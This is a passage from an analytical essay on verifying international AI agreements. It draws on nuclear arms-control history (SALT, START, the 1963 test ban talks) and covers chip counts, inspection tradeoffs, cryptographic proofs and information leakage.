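| Copies of the best known model | About 310 copies of a model with a trillion weights | SALT II | Misses secret models |
| Most computation possible | About $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP a year | START I | Ignores better algorithms |
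| Work actually done | Whatever the records show | New START | Needs continuous access |

The third rule is the easiest to defend. Negotiators would assume that every chip runs at full speed all year, so the owner could not argue that the chips were idle or doing something harmless. But the total depends on the precision assumed. An H100 is about twice as fast at reduced precision, so a cautious rule would assign the cluster about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

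A missile's capacity also limits the damage it can do, because its engines can lift only so much weight and there is a limit to how light a nuclear warhead can be. A chip's speed limits how much arithmetic it can do, but nobody knows how capable a model a given amount of arithmetic could produce. A rule like START I's 40 percent formula would need a figure for the maximum capability per FLOP, and that figure could turn out to be too low whenever someone developed a new algorithm.

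Negotiators could try to correct for progress by raising the number assigned to each chip every year, but they do not know how fast to raise it. A state with one million H100s might have to cut its stock to 250,000 chips within two years to hold its overall ability constant, or to 400 chips, depending on whose estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Governments are unlikely to accept such a treaty.

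SALT II dealt with the same difficulty by freezing the number of warheads per missile. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on research into better algorithms, which the draft treaty on superintelligence partly includes. But outsiders cannot see a researcher trying out an idea on a few chips the way they could see a missile test.

The type rule would work better for running models than for training them. Once a state has demonstrated a model, a verifier could assume that every suitable cluster in the country is running as many copies as will fit. At 32 H100s per copy, this gives the table's figure of about 310 copies. The assumption is reasonable because weights are easy to copy. Negotiators could also count every cluster in the world as running the best model with published weights, since anyone can download it. The number of copies would still change if engineers found a way to store the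 model in less memory.

However, the rule would reward a state for hiding its best model, since its clusters would be counted as running only the strongest model it had shown. Glenn's objection is much stronger for AI than it was for missiles. Vance could answer that nobody would rely on a warhead system without testing it, and that a test would be visible, but a developer can test a secret model thousands of times inside a building.

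Assuming the worst also does more harm when most of the things counted are civilian. The Soviet Union lost some room under a military ceiling when SALT II counted all 180 silos at the disputed fields as multiple-warhead launchers. An AI treaty that treated every large cluster as a possible training site would count civilian chips and a weapons laboratory's chips against the same limit, and a government might have to close useful services to make room for the laboratory.

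The nuclear treaties offer some hope that a crude first agreement can lead to a better one. The two sides first counted what satellites could see. As they accepted more inspection, they added rules about types, then counted warheads by assigned numbers, and finally counted real warheads. This took from 1972 to 2011. An AI agreement would have less time to improve, because even if the computation needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 2,000-fold in seven years, the time between SALT I and SALT II. An agreement that began by counting chips would therefore need a date for revising its limits, and preferably an early commitment to let inspectors see what the chips are doing.

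START I's conditions for removing warheads suggest what a data center's owner could offer in return for a lower count. A cluster that only serves customers might count for less if its owner removed the fast connections between servers that large training runs normally use, and did so across the whole site. Inspectors could confirm the change without reading any customer's data. But technicians could reinstall the cables much faster than a missile force could replace its warhead platforms, so inspectors would have to keep returning.

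## What access costs the inspected state

Training runs and weights are hard to observe largely because outsiders have no access to them. States could agree to grant access, but their willingness would depend on what else inspectors might learn. Inspectors who return every few weeks to check a data center's cables will also see its guards, spare capacity and broken equipment. A government might turn them away for that reason even if it had nothing forbidden to hide.

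### Informative enough and safe enough

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting the inspected state's security. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to make sure that it does not. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming itself than by keeping the agreement.

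Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheat pays $k$ for the attempt, gains $G$ if it succeeds, and loses the benefits of the agreement, $S$, once the other side finds out. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay if

$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G-k.$$

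If $\lambda$ is 20 percent, $G$ is 40, $k$ is 1 and $S$ is 10, inspectors have to detect at least 62.5 percent of attempts. If any inspection that thorough would also expose the country's air defenses and make an attack attractive, no agreement is possible. If inspectors could detect up to 80 percent of attempts before an attack became attractive, any detection rate between 62.5 and 80 percent would allow an agreement.

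Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the cheating, because the state could let inspectors see everything. Mistrust alone therefore does not explain why agreements fail. Agreement is hardest where a state keeps other secrets in the same places as the weapons, because inspections would expose those secrets too.

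Iraq was an extreme case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them. But he also lived in them, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

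A state may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal how far some of its stocks of war material had dwindled. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but never agreed on limits for armies and air forces.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much fear of inspections contributed to the failure to stop them. Officials can also complain about spying to avoid a treaty they dislike for other reasons. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

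### Three inspections or seven

In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association, and both superpowers wanted to calm public fears about testing. They could monitor tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from a distance. But an underground test could look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

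The United States and the Soviet Union haggled over the number of visits for three years. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year in response to an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962 because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested between two and four. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Dean's conversations had taken place without an interpreter.

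By April 1963 the Western demand was down to seven inspections. In a joint letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". But they wanted to settle how the inspections would work before agreeing on a number, while Khrushchev wanted the number first.

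Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have made detection certain. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of which were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Scientists could estimate these odds, but each government had to decide how much doubt to accept.

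Kennedy tried to make the visits less revealing by offering to accept any reasonable security measures on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had arrived at the right place. He admitted that a tremor might occur at a sensitive defense installation, but thought the two sides could work around that. Khrushchev was probably worried about more than what inspectors might see on the way. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In a cable quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson added that Khrushchev probably cared even more about concealing his "relative weakness".

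On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

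The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They signed it three weeks after that meeting. The treaty eased worldwide anxiety about fallout, according to the National Security Archive (2003), but it did not stop weapons development. That same month, American agencies began preparing more powerful underground tests.

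The wider ban faced obstacles besides fear of spying. Khrushchev also argued that inspections were unnecessary, since the Americans had detected an unannounced Soviet underground test from outside the country. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed for a return to testing. Even if the two sides had agreed on five visits a year, the wider ban might still have failed.

### Missiles, fermenters and chips

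How much an inspected state has to reveal depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who place technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is highly integrated, a close look exposes more information unrelated to the treaty.

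Missiles in silos are a favorable case for inspection because they are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Partly for these reasons, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections, although Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

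AI chips, training runs and weights fall at different points on the two scales:

| Technology | Telling forbidden from permitted | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Fairly easy | Low: mainly nuclear deterrence |
| AI chips | Easy under a limit on numbers, hard under a limit on purpose | High: companies, scientists, armed forces |
| Training runs | Hard without records | Medium: few developers, but models for many purposes |
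| Weights | Very hard without running the model | High: one model can serve hospitals, banks and spies |
| Biotechnology | Hard | High: medicine, food, industry |

How much inspectors need to know about chips depends on the rule. Under a cap on the total number, they do not need to know what any chip is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles to prevent their rivals from building mechanized armies. Such a ban would have been easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles alone, but civilians would have lost their cars and trucks. A chip cap similarly protects secrets but restricts harmless uses.

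Inspectors who check training runs need to know much more. Daley expects they might learn how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Even counting chips could reveal a site's security systems, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The paper adds that some verification methods could uncover unknown properties of a model and so help a rival improve its own.

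### Checks that return only yes or no

Engineers can sometimes make access less harmful to the inspected state. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Its negotiators later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. The sensor would reveal whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, but not the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit this narrower access with helping make the 1987 treaty possible. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence more than military strength.

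Baker considers such methods one of the two main preparations for an AI treaty. They would have to check hardware without exposing private data, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount. A sealed facility that re-runs samples of a developer's work and returns only "pass" or "fail" would be the closest equivalent to the missile sensor.

When Harack and colleagues rated data center rules as verifiable within five years, they assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that treaties might have to cover some of it. Their recommendations include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, letting both sides examine the verification equipment, and keeping the content of tests secret.

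The inspected state can check open equipment for hidden transmitters. Secret test questions are riskier for the model's owner, who cannot easily confirm that they relate to the treaty. For example, a test of biological skills could include questions designed to reveal how the developer trained the model. The verifier could commit to its questions in advance and disclose them after retiring them, so that the owner could at least discover an abuse later.

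Even a handful of yes-or-no answers can leak a good deal. Suppose a verifier may ask whether a training run exceeded any number of FLOP it chooses, and already knows that the total lies between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After ten answers, the range is a factor of

$$10^{3/2^{10}} \approx 1.007,$$

so the verifier knows the total to within 0.7 percent. A treaty that fixed a single threshold would prevent this. But if the verifier asked every day whether the run had passed that threshold, the first "yes" would still reveal the date.

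Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal nothing beyond the answer itself, but they are slow to produce. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full cryptographic proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. At 300 seconds each, proving a million answers a day would take about 3,500 machines, although one machine could prove a sample of 300 answers in 25 hours. The largest models have hundreds of times as many weights.

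Their own method takes much less work, but it exposes some of the model's internal values. The provider commits to all the intermediate steps of a computation with linked hashes, then reveals a few values along random paths from the answer back to the question. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks for checks that are quick and leak nothing. It cites earlier research that found limits on quick checks for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy does not matter.

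A sealed facility would serve some of the same purpose as a neutral third party, which Coe and Vaynman suggest as another way to confirm compliance without passing on secrets. One side could secretly infiltrate either one and learn more than it was meant to, as the United States reportedly did with the inspections in Iraq.

### More secrets from the same access

Daley doubts that technical progress will steadily make agreement easier, because better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data. Repeated reports that a laboratory is complying may reveal the timing of its experiments, and records of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power consumption to work out when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI. Vaynman had warned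 of the general problem in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), asking whether states can demonstrate control over the information that any new monitoring technology collects.

In Daley's account, the problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears analysis of its data restricts access to it, which makes its rival less sure the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Something similar happened during the test ban talks. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions that made this look easiest.

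Daley's remedy is "filterability". The system should separate out information that inspectors do not need, rather than relying only on their promise to ignore it, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

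The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure the size of the effect. Better analysis can also reduce the need for access. In Coe and Vaynman's account, satellites made SALT I possible because each side could count launchers without entering the other's territory. Similarly, if a rival can already estimate a data center's capacity from its cooling towers, an official chip count reveals little new. Better analysis is therefore most likely to help with verifying large buildings and to cause problems with verifying what happens inside them, where the verifier depends on the owner for data.

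Negotiators could compare the stages by asking how much a verifier would learn about the abilities that concern it for each secret the owner exposed:

| Access | What the verifier learns | What else could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most computation the site could perform | Reserves, security systems |
| Metering power | Whether the chips are probably training a model | Timing of experiments, outages |
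| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the records are true and the run followed the rules | Data and methods, if the seal fails |
| Testing the weights | What the model can do at least | The whole model, if the seal fails |
| Sampling records of use | What people do with the model | Private conversations, military plans |

A sealed test of the weights has the best ratio in the table as long as the seal holds, but a single leak could destroy the model's entire value to its owner. If the model were worth $10 billion and each test had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the expected loss would be $10 million per test. A company might accept that, but a government that relied on the model for its defense might not accept any risk of a leak.

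How much the inspected state must reveal also depends on the agreement's aim. An agreement to slow AI development could rely heavily on chip counts, which expose relatively little, but one against misuse would need records of use, which may contain more secrets than anything else at the site.
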